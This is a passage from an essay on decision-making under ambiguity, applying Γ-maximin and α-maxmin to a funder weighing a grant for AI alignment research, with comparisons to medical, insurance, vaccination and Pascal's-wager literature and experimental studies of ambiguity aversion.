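The same explanation works for the funder. In the world framing, the sure alternative's expected value runs from −399.7 to −19.7, a spread of 380, and the agenda's runs from −399.6 to −19.8, a slightly narrower spread of 379.8. In the difference framing, the sure alternative has no spread, while the agenda's value runs from 0.02 to 4.0. Aversion to spread therefore favours the agenda in the world framing and counts against it in the difference framing.

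The article also adds the option of a diagnostic test, with treatment only if the result is positive. Ambiguity aversion about the diagnosis makes testing more attractive if the doctor would otherwise leave the patient alone, because testing narrows the spread, but less attractive if she would otherwise treat, because treating at once narrows it further. Ambiguity aversion could therefore raise or lower the overall demand for tests. Similarly, a funder who scores the resulting world and would otherwise support the agenda may see little reason to wait for a better estimate of the hazard.

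However, she faces both medical problems at once, and they have opposite effects on her choice. At the midpoints, she expects the agenda to gain about 1.16 units. In the world framing, her pessimism raises the hazard from 0.21 to 0.40, which almost doubles the gain, but it also lowers the efficacy from 0.0055 to 0.001, which divides the gain by 5.5. The gain drops to 0.4, so her pessimism counts against the agenda on balance even here. She funds it only because 0.4 is still more than 0.3. In the difference framing, she uses the lowest figures for both hazard and efficacy, and the gain falls to 0.02.

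### Self-protection

Insurance economists call spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes it smaller "self-insurance". An alignment grant is self-protection. The insurance results on self-protection seem at first to disagree with the medical ones. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, conclude that ambiguity aversion tends to reduce self-protection. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, finds that ambiguity aversion increases it.

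The two results rest on different assumptions about what the spending achieves. Alary and colleagues mainly consider spending that lowers the probability of a loss by the same amount in every scenario, such as from 40% to 39% or from 2% to 1%. Snow assumes that spending lowers it by the same proportion, such as from 40% to 36% or from 2% to 1.8%. The agenda fits Snow's assumption because funding it reduces the probability of catastrophe from p to p(1 − s), so at any given efficacy it prevents more harm where the hazard is higher.

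Alary and colleagues prove a more general condition that accounts for both results. Ambiguity aversion makes a person spend more on protection if an extra unit of spending is worth more in the scenarios where she expects to do worse, and less if it is worth more where she expects to do better. The agenda adds psL, which is larger when the hazard is high and the world is worse, so ambiguity about the hazard favours it. But psL is also larger when the efficacy is high and the funded world is better, so ambiguity about the efficacy counts against it. Both conclusions match those of the medical model.

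When a precaution cuts the probability of a loss by the same amount in every scenario, its benefit is also the same, and ambiguity matters only through the cost. Paying for the precaution hurts a risk-averse person more if she also suffers the loss. If she is pessimistic about how likely the loss is, she expects paying for it to hurt more and, under fairly standard assumptions, buys less of it. The funder's model leaves out this effect, since the 0.3 units she gives up by funding the agenda count equally in every state.

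In that model, if the agenda cut the hazard by the same amount whatever its level, she would make the same choice in both framings, as with Buchak's existential insurance. The framing can reverse her choice only if she is unsure of the hazard and the agenda does more good where the hazard is higher.

A plan to make the catastrophe less damaging has the same property. Suppose that for the price of the grant she could store food and seeds that would reduce the loss from 1,000 units to 999. The stores would add one unit if the catastrophe happened and nothing otherwise, so their expected gain would range from 0.02 to 0.40. She would buy them in the world framing and refuse in the difference framing, as she would with an agenda whose efficacy was known to be 0.001. This agrees with Alary and colleagues, and Snow before them, who found that ambiguity aversion increases self-insurance against a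 loss.

These papers on self-protection use the smooth ambiguity model rather than Γ-maximin, but the direction of their results should carry over, since the supplement to the medical paper notes that Γ-maximin is the limit of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion becomes extreme. Timing may matter too. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers people who, like a research funder, must pay for protection before the uncertainty is resolved, and derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion makes them buy more protection.

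Courbage and Peter (2021), in *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, apply α-maxmin directly. In their model, a vaccine lowers the probability of sickness by a fixed amount, whatever the initial probability, and may cause side effects. For an ambiguity-averse person, ambiguity about the vaccine's efficacy or side effects always makes vaccination less attractive, while ambiguity about the chance of falling ill can make it more or less attractive. A higher chance of illness doesn't make the fixed reduction more valuable. It affects the decision only because side effects may be harder or easier to bear for someone who is already sick.

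Ambiguity about the severity of the illness has a different effect, because preventing a case is worth more if the illness is worse. Courbage and Peter find that it usually encourages vaccination, especially when side effects are rare. They warn that reducing uncertainty about a disease can therefore discourage some people from getting vaccinated. Similarly, in the world framing, the study that ruled out hazards above 0.25 would lead the funder to withdraw her grant.

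### Unneeded work and failed work

A research project for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative applied α-maxmin to a very similar choice. A donor can support work to prevent an existential catastrophe or "proximate" projects that do good sooner. A good future is worth 100 units and the proximate projects add 1. In one case, the donor knows that risk reduction would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, but not whether a catastrophe is coming:

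| | Catastrophe unless prevented | No catastrophe coming |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate projects | 1 | 101 |
| Risk reduction | 100 | 100 |

In the other case, she knows that the catastrophe will happen unless someone prevents it, but not whether risk reduction would work:

| | Risk reduction works | Risk reduction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate projects | 1 | 1 |
| Risk reduction | 100 | 0 |

The project's author concludes that an ambiguity-averse donor chooses risk reduction when she knows it would be enough, and the proximate projects when she knows only that it is needed. Under Γ-maximin that is correct. But suppose the donor has no idea which column holds, so that her credal set gives each column every probability from zero to one. When risk reduction would certainly be enough, it scores 100 and the proximate projects score

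$$1\alpha + 101(1-\alpha) = 101 - 100\alpha,$$

so risk reduction wins at any α above 0.01. When it is certainly needed, it scores 100(1 − α) against 1, and it wins at any α below 0.99. A donor with α = 0.8 is clearly averse to ambiguity, yet she would still choose risk reduction in the second case, by 20 to 1. Raising α does count against risk reduction there, but with these payoffs it changes the choice only when she is almost as pessimistic as she can be.

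The second matrix is the first with the value of doing nothing subtracted from each column. Doing nothing would leave a world worth 0 if a catastrophe is coming and 100 if not, so the subtraction leaves 1 and 1 for the proximate projects, and 100 and 0 for risk reduction. A donor who scores only the difference she makes therefore gives work that nobody needed the same score as work that failed. If she scores the resulting world instead, unneeded work scores higher, because it leaves her with a good future rather than a catastrophe.

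The author thinks it more plausible that people can be sure an intervention is needed than that it would be enough, and infers that ambiguity aversion would push donors away from reducing existential risk. This reasoning is doubtful for alignment research. In the running example, the funder is unsure whether the research is needed and whether it would be enough, and even the highest hazard she considers reasonable leaves a 60% chance that no catastrophe is coming. If she scores the resulting world, her doubt about whether the research is needed makes her fund it.

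## When does a pessimist still refuse, even with catastrophe in view?

A Γ-maximin funder who scores the resulting world can still refuse the grant if the research might be worthless or do harm, however bad the catastrophe would be. In the running example, she makes the grant because even the weakest research her advisers consider possible is worth 0.4 units at a hazard of 0.40.

### Research that might be worthless

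One adviser who reasonably thinks the research might be worthless is enough to make the funder refuse, just as when she knew the hazard. If the hazard runs from 0.02 to 0.40 and the efficacy from 0 to 0.01 (illustrative figures again), then in her worst case funding the agenda is worth −400, the same as doing nothing, while the sure alternative is worth −399.7.

Pascal's wager has the same weak point. Pascal argued that a person should bet on God's existence because the reward is infinite if God exists, and any positive probability of an infinite reward outweighs the finite burdens of a religious life. But Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that infinity multiplied by zero is zero on the usual convention, so the wager fails for someone who gives God's existence a probability of zero. In *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, Hájek (2000) extended this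 objection to agnostics whose range of probabilities includes zero as well as positive values.

Neiva's *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* applies Γ-maximin to such an agnostic. The agnostic's lowest expected value for betting on God is the value of a religious life in a world without God. If unbelievers are no worse off when God exists than when he doesn't, the choice depends only on whether a religious or a secular life is better in a godless world. The infinite reward doesn't affect the choice, just as the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the funder's.

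Some philosophers reply that a reasonable range never includes zero. Duncan (2003) argues in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* that a range that includes zero is dogmatic, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. The agnostic's range would still start at zero after a booming voice from above and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky. Rinard (2018) argues in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* that no rational agent's range includes zero for any contingent proposition (one that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false). Neiva accepts the charge of dogmatism but rejects a general ban on zeros, because someone who learns that a proposition is true normally gives its negation a probability of zero.

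The charge seems right for alignment research too. If the funder's range of efficacies includes zero, her lowest estimate would stay at zero even if researchers later solved every problem on the agenda. She can take the sceptical adviser seriously without including zero. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, distinguishes allowing that an event's objective chance may be zero from giving the event a probability of zero. A funder who is 90% sure that the agenda cannot work, and otherwise gives it a 1% chance, should put its efficacy at 0.001.

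Ruling out zero efficacy may not be enough to persuade the pessimist, because her possible loss is finite. In Pascal's wager, the reward is infinite, so any positive probability is enough. With a loss of 1,000 units and a highest hazard of 0.40, she accepts the agenda only if its lowest efficacy is above 0.00075. If the lowest efficacy is 0.0001, the agenda's worst-case gain is 0.04 and she still refuses.

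A zero in the range of hazards has a different effect. Duncan considers a God who punishes unbelievers. The worst case for an unbeliever is then that God exists, so a pessimist may have reason to believe even if her range of probabilities for God's existence includes zero. If the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as mistaken belief, Γ-maximin permits unbelief only when her highest probability for God's existence is at most one in a thousand. She is unsure whether the threat is real but sure that belief would protect her. Similarly, a funder who considered hazards from 0 to 0.40 and efficacies from 0.001 upwards would still make the grant in the world framing, by the same margin of 0.1. In the difference framing, she would refuse if either range included zero.

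### Total ignorance

Now suppose the funder considers every hazard and every efficacy from 0 to 1 reasonable, in any combination. If she funds the agenda, the resulting world is worth −p(1 − s)L. This is lowest, at −1,000, when catastrophe is certain and the research is useless. It is highest, at 0, when no catastrophe is coming or the research is sure to avert it. The world with the sure alternative is worth between −999.7 and 0.3. Under α-maxmin, the scores are

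$$V_{\alpha}(\text{agenda}) = \alpha(-1000) + (1-\alpha)(0) = -1000\alpha,$$

$$V_{\alpha}(\text{sure alternative}) = \alpha(-999.7) + (1-\alpha)(0.3) = 0.3 - 1000\alpha.$$

The sure alternative beats the agenda by 0.3 at every α, so even a complete optimist, with α = 0, refuses the agenda. If she takes the sure alternative, her best case is a world without catastrophe plus 0.3. If she funds the agenda, her best case is the same world without the 0.3. The agenda and not funding it both score −1,000α, so α-maxmin gives the agenda no value.

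This result depends on both ranges starting at zero, not on their upper limits of 1. The agenda would still lose by 0.3 at every α if the hazard ran from 0 to 0.40 and the efficacy from 0 to 0.01.

In the difference framing, the agenda's gain ranges from 0 to 1,000, so its score is 1,000(1 − α), which is above 0.3 at any α below 0.9997. Almost any funder who gives some weight to the best case would therefore make the grant when she scores the improvement, but refuse it when she scores the resulting world. Under Γ-maximin, switching from the difference framing to the world framing could only turn a refusal into a grant, but under α-maxmin it can also turn a grant into a refusal.

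If the set contains every probability function, Γ-maximin is equivalent to plain maximin, which scores the agenda at −1,000 unless its success is certain. If success were certain, the score would rise to 0, and plain maximin would favour the agenda even if the hazard's probability were one in a trillion.

Duncan recalls three conditions under which John Rawls thought it reasonable to use maximin. The probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the worst outcome of the chosen option must still be satisfactory, and the rejected options must have intolerable worst outcomes. The funder's choice fails the second condition because the sure alternative can leave her with −999.7, which is far from satisfactory.

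It is doubtful whether anyone should be as ignorant as this case requires. Rinard's 2013 paper attributes to several philosophers, including James Joyce and Brian Weatherson, the view that a person with no evidence about a proposition should have a set of probability functions that together assign it every value from 0 to 1. Rinard objects that someone who knows that one urn holds only green marbles, and knows nothing about the colours in another, should obviously be more confident of drawing green from the first, so no function in her set can make green certain from the second. Leaving out the endpoints does not solve the problem, because she should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn in which all but one of a million marbles are green than from the urn she knows nothing about.

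Her other objection is that total ignorance can make learning impossible. Suppose either all the marbles in an urn are green or only one in ten is, and a person's probability that they are all green ranges from 0 to 1. The person then draws four billion marbles, replacing each one, and all of them are green. The range is still 0 to 1, because for any number of draws, some of the probability functions representing the person's beliefs started close enough to zero to remain low.

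A funder can use similar comparisons to narrow her range. She might ask whether she is more confident that the agenda would avert a coming catastrophe than that she would draw one of 8 white marbles from an urn of 10,000. If so, the agenda's lowest efficacy is at least 0.0008. With a highest hazard of 0.40, its worst-case gain is then at least 0.32, just enough to win the grant in the world framing.

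### Research that might backfire

Alignment research could also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping companies build more capable AI systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. People often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the method, and it made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. One reply is that companies had a strong commercial reason to develop something similar anyway, so the research may not have sped them up much. Theoretical agendas are further from any product, though a good theory of how agents learn might also help people build more capable ones.

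To allow for this, let *s* stand for the proportion by which the agenda reduces the hazard, and let its lowest value be −0.001. If the hazard is 0.40, funding the agenda could then raise it to 0.4004, at a cost of 0.4 units. The lowest expected values are:

| | Value of the resulting world | Improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fund | −400 | 0 |
| Sure alternative | −399.7 | 0.3 |
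| Fund the agenda | −400.4 | −0.4 |

A Γ-maximin funder now ranks the agenda last in both framings, below even leaving the money unspent. The framings agree because the worst case in both is a high hazard. A proportional change in the hazard has the largest effect when the hazard is already high. This made research that reduces the hazard a hedge, but it also means that research that increases the hazard does the most harm when the world is in the most danger. If the funder became more worried about AI and raised her highest hazard to 0.80, the worst-case loss would double to 0.8, giving her a stronger reason to refuse.

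The possibility of harm alone does not produce this result, because *s* is a net figure. Research with a 1% chance of averting a coming catastrophe and a smaller chance of making one more likely can reduce the hazard overall. The lowest value of *s* is negative only if the funder finds it reasonable to expect more harm than good. Even then, a funder who used the midpoints would expect a gain of about 0.95 and make the grant.

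The effect of a higher hazard also depends on how the research backfires. If *s* is negative, the added danger grows in proportion to the existing danger. Suppose instead that the agenda's efficacy is at least 0.001, but that it might also cause a catastrophe in one in a thousand of the cases where none was coming. At a hazard of 0.40, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.4 and cause one of 0.6. At a hazard of 0.02, it would prevent 0.02 and cause 0.98. The funder still refuses in both framings, but in the world framing a higher p_hi now weakens her objection, because there are fewer cases in which the research could cause a catastrophe that wasn't already coming. She makes the grant if p_hi is above 0.65.

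For work that speeds up AI development, the right model probably lies between these two. Faster progress does little damage if AI would be safe on any schedule or disastrous on any schedule. It does the most damage if a few more years of preparation would prevent disaster. A pessimist worried about backfire therefore cannot tell from a high hazard alone whether her case for refusing is stronger or weaker.

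### A future worse than extinction

In the cases so far, averting the catastrophe has always left a good future. But research that only partly succeeded might stop AI systems from killing everyone and still leave most people in misery. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that if the best future is the one with the most happiness minus suffering, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer hastening human extinction to preventing it. He does not endorse this conclusion, and he expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

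His model has four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | $10^{11}$ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

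A donation can raise or lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, preventing extinction adds about a billion units of expected utility.

Pettigrew then uses Buchak's theory of risk aversion, which gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. The theory replaces the probability *x* of getting at least a certain amount of utility with a function R(*x*), which he sets to *x*<sup>k</sup>. An outcome's weight is R of the probability of doing at least that well, minus R of the probability of doing better. When k is 1, this is ordinary expected utility. When k is 1.5, the long happy future has a weight of about 0.00000003 and the long miserable one about 0.00000015. The miserable future therefore counts nearly five times as much, although it is 100 times less likely,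 and preventing extinction makes the prospect worse. This aversion to risk is not extreme, since a birdwatcher who had it would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35.

The result depends on the values in the table. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, a person with k = 1.5 would prefer to prevent extinction. More risk-averse people would need a larger increase.

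Pettigrew's argument concerns risk aversion, not ambiguity. Each of his probabilities is a single number, so the credal set has one member, and both Γ-maximin and α-maxmin favour preventing extinction. Either rule would count a miserable future against an alignment grant only if the funder were unsure what averting a catastrophe would lead to.

Suppose a good future is worth 0, extinction −1,000 and a miserable future −10,000. Let *m* be the probability that people saved from extinction end up in the miserable future. Averting extinction gains 1,000 − 10,000*m* units on average, which is negative when *m* is above 0.1. If the funder thinks *m* could be as high as 0.2, averting extinction loses 1,000 units in her worst case. With a hazard of 0.40 and an efficacy of 0.01, the agenda then has an expected loss of 4 units, and she refuses to fund it in both framings. Her worst case now includes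 the highest efficacy, because research that keeps more people alive also exposes more of them to a miserable future.

Pettigrew thinks his conclusion may apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines the leader of a group of eight roped climbers who must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and he thinks she should descend. In general, he says, someone making a choice that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both respects them properly and gives acceptable results when the choice affects who will exist.

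Hastening extinction may be a poor way to avoid a miserable future, even for someone who is risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that working directly against the possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism, could be more effective. For the same reduction in the probability of misery, making better futures more likely is preferable to making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that extinction could happen voluntarily. The more plausible means, including weapons and faster progress towards dangerous AI, could make a miserable future more likely. For example, an advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

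Their reply supports alignment research that also makes the future better if humanity survives. Making AI systems obey whoever controls them might not be enough, since Pettigrew's miserable future could be one where a small oligarchy enslaves most people. With the illustrative values above and the original range of efficacies, a Γ-maximin funder who scores the resulting world makes the grant only if her highest estimate of *m* is below 0.025.

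## How does the weight on pessimism change the verdict?

So far the funder has mostly judged each option by its worst case, which is α-maxmin with α = 1. If she also gives some weight to the best case, more pessimism can count for or against the agenda, depending on the framing. With the same illustrative ranges as before, a hazard of 0.02 to 0.40 and an efficacy of 0.001 to 0.01, she makes the grant only if α is above 0.5 in the world framing, or below about 0.93 in the difference framing.

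### The conditions

In the world framing, as before, the worst case for every option is at p_hi (and at s_lo, if she funds the agenda). The best case is at p_lo and s_hi. The two scores are therefore

$$V_{\alpha}(\text{agenda}) = -\alpha\, p_{hi}(1-s_{lo})L - (1-\alpha)\, p_{lo}(1-s_{hi})L,$$

$$V_{\alpha}(\text{sure alternative}) = -\alpha\, p_{hi}L - (1-\alpha)\, p_{lo}L + b.$$

When she subtracts one from the other, the terms without *s* cancel, and she funds the agenda if

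$$[\alpha\, p_{hi}\, s_{lo} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{lo}\, s_{hi}]\,L > b.$$

In the difference framing, the agenda's gain of psL is lowest when hazard and efficacy are both low and highest when both are high, so the condition is

$$[\alpha\, p_{lo}\, s_{lo} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{hi}\, s_{hi}]\,L > b.$$

If she knows the hazard, both conditions reduce to p[αs_lo + (1 − α)s_hi]L > b, which is the research-only framing.

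The table gives the left-hand side of each condition, which is how much the agenda outscores doing nothing. She makes the grant when this value is above 0.3.

| α | Research-only framing (p = 0.1) | Difference framing | World framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
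| Funds the agenda if | α < 0.78 | α < 0.93 | α > 0.5 |

The research-only threshold depends heavily on the hazard she takes as known. The threshold rises to about 0.95 when that hazard is 0.21, the midpoint of the range. She refuses at every α if the known hazard is below 0.03, and makes the grant at every α if it is above 0.3.

The difference and world framings give the same verdict on funding for any α between 0.5 and 0.93, so the reversal under Γ-maximin occurs only at the most pessimistic end of the scale. A second reversal occurs below 0.5, where the funder supports the agenda under the difference framing but refuses it under the world framing.

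### Why an optimist refuses

In the world framing, even a complete optimist, with α = 0, turns down the long shot, because her best case is mainly one in which catastrophe is unlikely. At a hazard of 0.02, the most effective research gains only 0.2 units, so she spends the money elsewhere. Her optimism about the world lowers the value of the research by more than her optimism about the research raises it. The doctor with an ambiguous diagnosis behaves the same way, since a low α makes her assume that the patient is probably well.

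In the difference framing, the optimist's best case is a hazard of 0.40, because her grant would achieve the most there. This is a strange kind of optimism, since it means treating a dangerous world as the best case.

Looking at the whole world therefore helps the agenda only if the funder is pessimistic enough. The agenda's lead over doing nothing in the world framing, minus its lead in the difference framing, is

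$$(p_{hi}-p_{lo})\,[\alpha\, s_{lo} - (1-\alpha)\, s_{hi}]\,L.$$

This is positive only when α is above s_hi/(s_lo + s_hi), which is about 0.91 in the example. The range of hazards affects the size of the gap between the framings, but not which one is more favorable to the agenda. If she knew the efficacy, the threshold would be 0.5, so any aversion to ambiguity would make the world framing more favorable. If her advisers disagreed about the efficacy by a factor of a hundred, the threshold would be 0.99.

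An α of 0.5 is not neutral either. It gives the agenda a lead of 0.30 in one framing and 2.01 in the other, while a funder who used the midpoint hazard and efficacy would expect a gain of about 1.16, the average of the two. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* lists as a drawback of α-maxmin that it does not include expected utility as a special case unless there is no ambiguity. The supplement also considers a model by Gajdos and colleagues that replaces the highest expected value with the expected value at the average probability. If the funder used the midpoints as her averages, she would support the agenda at every weight on the worst case in the world framing, and at weights below about 0.75 in the difference framing. The optimist would no longer refuse the agenda, because putting no weight on the worst case would then mean using ordinary expected value.

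### When pessimism favours the grant

In the world framing, raising α shifts weight from the product p_lo s_hi to the product p_hi s_lo. This helps the agenda when p_hi s_lo is the larger of the two. As long as neither range includes zero, that means

$$\frac{p_{hi}}{p_{lo}} > \frac{s_{hi}}{s_{lo}}.$$

More pessimism favours funding exactly when the ratio of the highest hazard to the lowest is larger than the same ratio for efficacy. In the example, the ratio is 20 for hazard and only 10 for efficacy, so more pessimism strengthens the case for funding. In the difference framing, more pessimism can only weaken that case, because p_lo s_lo is never larger than p_hi s_hi.

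Changing the range of efficacies alone can change the direction. In this table, the hazard still runs from 0.02 to 0.40, and the middle columns show the agenda's lead over doing nothing in the world framing.

| Efficacy | Highest divided by lowest | Lead at α = 0 | Lead at α = 1 | Funds the agenda if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | α > 0.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | any α |
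| 0.0005 to 0.02 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 | α < 0.5 |

If the highest efficacy is doubled, α no longer affects the verdict. Halving the lowest efficacy as well reverses the original result, so that only a funder who leans towards optimism makes the grant, even though she is scoring the whole world, including the catastrophe.

The last row may better describe theoretical alignment research. A hazard cannot exceed 1, so if the lowest reasonable hazard is 0.02, the highest is at most 50 times as large. Two advisers who put an agenda's chance of success at one in a hundred and one in ten thousand disagree by a factor of 100. With a spread that wide, pessimism counts against the agenda however high the highest hazard is.

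If the hazard's range starts at zero and the efficacy's does not, putting more weight on pessimism always strengthens the case for the grant. With a hazard of 0 to 0.40 and the original efficacies, the agenda's lead is 0.4α, so she makes the grant when α is above 0.75. If only the efficacy's range starts at zero, more weight on pessimism always weakens the case.

### A high α or a wide range

All of these thresholds assume that the funder knows her α and her credal set separately, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three people face Ellsberg's unknown urn, and each has a credal set for black that runs from 0.5 − d to 0.5 + d. A $100 bet on either colour then scores

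$$50 - (2\alpha - 1)\,100d.$$

One of them considers only probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55 and has α = 1. Another considers 0.4 to 0.6 and has α = 0.75. The third thinks any mixture of balls is possible and has α = 0.55. All three score the bet at 45, and they would also agree about every other bet on the colour of a ball from that urn, because only the product of 2α − 1 and *d* affects their choices. Nobody could tell from those choices which of them was the extreme pessimist. Hartmann (2021) says it is well known that the model can represent the same preferences in more than one way.

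The funder faces the same trade-off when she knows the hazard. At a hazard of 0.1, a funder with α = 0.75 and efficacies from 0.001 to 0.01 chooses as if the efficacy were 0.00325. A Γ-maximin funder who has ruled out efficacies below 0.00325 does the same. Both make the grant, but they have to justify it to their colleagues differently. A sceptic can use evidence to dispute the lower limit, because it is a claim about the research, but it is unclear what evidence would count against α, which is an attitude.

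When the hazard is ambiguous too, lowering α is no longer equivalent to narrowing the credal set. At α = 0.75, the agenda's lead over doing nothing is about 1.02 in the difference framing and 0.35 in the world framing. Under Γ-maximin, the lead in the difference framing can never exceed the lead in the world framing, because of the same inequality that allowed the verdict to change in only one direction. A funder who reported both figures therefore could not be using Γ-maximin with any credal set.

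### Separating attitude from evidence

In 2004, Ghirardato and colleagues aimed to separate the set of probability functions, C, from the weight on pessimism, α. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if a person still prefers it after both are mixed with any third option in any proportion. C contains the probability functions that agree on all of those comparisons, and α describes how the person chooses in the remaining cases.

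But the C found in this way need not be the one she started with. If she considers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 and has α = 0.75, she makes the same choices as a Γ-maximiser whose range is 0.45 to 0.55, so the method gives her the narrower range and an α of 1. *The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2011) similarly proves that when the number of states is finite, α-maxmin preferences satisfy all of the 2004 axioms only if α is 0 (pure optimism) or 1 (pure pessimism). The paper also gives an example with infinitely many states in which the axioms can be satisfied.

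Because the funder's choice has only three states, she can't use an α of 0.75 without violating at least one of the axioms that were supposed to justify it. Her choice could still be rational, since she might reasonably reject the axiom that any two options with the same range of expected values are equally good. But she can't cite the 2004 theorem in support of an intermediate α.

Later work repairs the foundations by using more information about the decision maker. *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues, 2022) considers an endless sequence of similar trials and lets people bet on long-run frequencies. With the unknown urn, a person would repeatedly draw a ball and replace it, and bet on the eventual share of black. These bets reveal which probabilities matter to her, so her credal set no longer has to be inferred from the same choices as her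 α. The method suits urns, and perhaps diseases, better than AI, because the AI hazard is a single possible catastrophe with no long-run frequency to bet on. One could imagine a long series of research agendas, but they would hardly be similar trials.

Another approach uses two rankings, one containing only the comparisons a person is confident about and one for when she must choose. In the version by Bardier and colleagues, she is confident that one option is better only if its best and worst expected values are both at least as high as the other's. They show that completing this partial ranking under the usual axioms leads to α-maxmin with the same weight for every option. The weight is unique if the partial ranking leaves any comparison undecided.

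The funder's problem is one of these undecided cases. In the world framing, the agenda has the better worst case and the sure alternative has the better best case. In the difference framing, the reverse is true. Neither option is confidently better in either framing, so the ranking depends on α. The funder still has to find her own α by making forced choices.

### Measuring α with urns

She could estimate her α with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose she accepts that the unknown urn might hold anything from 0 to 100 black balls, and considers a bet on black as good as a known chance *q* of winning. Her α is then 1 − *q*. Few people are pessimistic enough about urns to refuse the grant in the difference framing, where she would have to value the unknown urn no more than an urn with 7 winning balls in 100, or in the research-only framing at a hazard of 0.1, where the figure is 22 in 100.

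Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann put questions of this kind to 501 people in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), later published as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018). An opaque bag held 100 chips in either two possible colours or ten, and each subject first picked a colour. Neither the subjects nor the experimenters knew the proportions, so the natural estimate for any one colour was 50% or 10%. Drawing the chosen colour won €20 in some groups and lost €20 from an initial endowment in others. Subjects chose between this bag and one with known odds of 50% or 10%, then went through a list of nine known probabilities to find the one they considered equivalent to the opaque bag.

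| Bet | Chose the ambiguous bag | Median equivalent probability | Chose it, leaving out neutral subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, about 50% likely | 38.9% | 0.48 | 15.4% |
| Lose €20, about 50% likely | 47.9% | 0.53 | 64.7% |
| Win €20, about 10% likely | 57.7% | 0.12 | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, about 10% likely | 63.0% | 0.09 | 28.0% |

Between 63% and 78% of the subjects in these four groups gave answers consistent with not caring about ambiguity at all, though some of them may have cared a little. The others followed a fourfold pattern, avoiding ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses and seeking it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Each percentage comes from only 17 to 26 people, and for unlikely losses the full sample leans towards seeking ambiguity. Still, Baillon and Bleichrodt found the same pattern when people bet on stock indices instead of coloured chips (*Testing Ambiguity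 Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, 2015).

A single α cannot produce this pattern. If a person's credal set for the two-colour bag is symmetric around 50%, an α above one half makes her dislike ambiguity about both gains and losses. This is a problem for a funder who hopes to use the same α in different framings. In the difference framing, the grant looks like an unlikely gain. In the world framing, she is choosing between prospects of loss. The loss might count as unlikely at a hazard of 0.02, but hardly at 0.40.

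The preference for ambiguity about unlikely gains is also easy to misread, because it can come from an optimist with a narrow range of possible chances in mind or a marked pessimist with a very wide one. The median subject treated the ten-colour bag as equivalent to a known 12% chance. If that subject thought the share of the chosen colour could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, the implied α is 0.4, which is mildly optimistic. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, the implied α is 0.88. The experiment did not measure which range people had in mind.

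The estimates by Dembo and colleagues have the same limitation. Their subjects divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in only one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. The fitted α, usually just above one half, is the weight on the worse of the two uncertain payoffs. Defining α this way assumes that people consider every possible split of the two thirds. A subject who considered only a narrow range of splits would need a higher α to make the same choices. The model explained the choices of 43% of subjects better than a model in which people act on a single probability distribution, which did better for 45%.

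### Policymakers and disagreeing experts

A funder might reasonably doubt that the choices of undergraduates betting €20 apply to her. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries, including 43 climate negotiators, at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. The participants chose between bets on Ellsberg's two urns. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one participant in 50 would play for real money. Of the 80, 46 preferred the known urn, 12 preferred the unknown one and 22 were indifferent. The policymakers were somewhat less averse to ambiguity than 189 students in Milan, 70% of whom preferred the known urn.

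Another of their urns is closer to the funder's situation. Two experts with excellent track records had assessed it, one reporting that all the balls were red and the other that they were all black. Here 41 of the policymakers preferred the known urn, 23 were indifferent and 16 preferred the urn the experts disagreed about.

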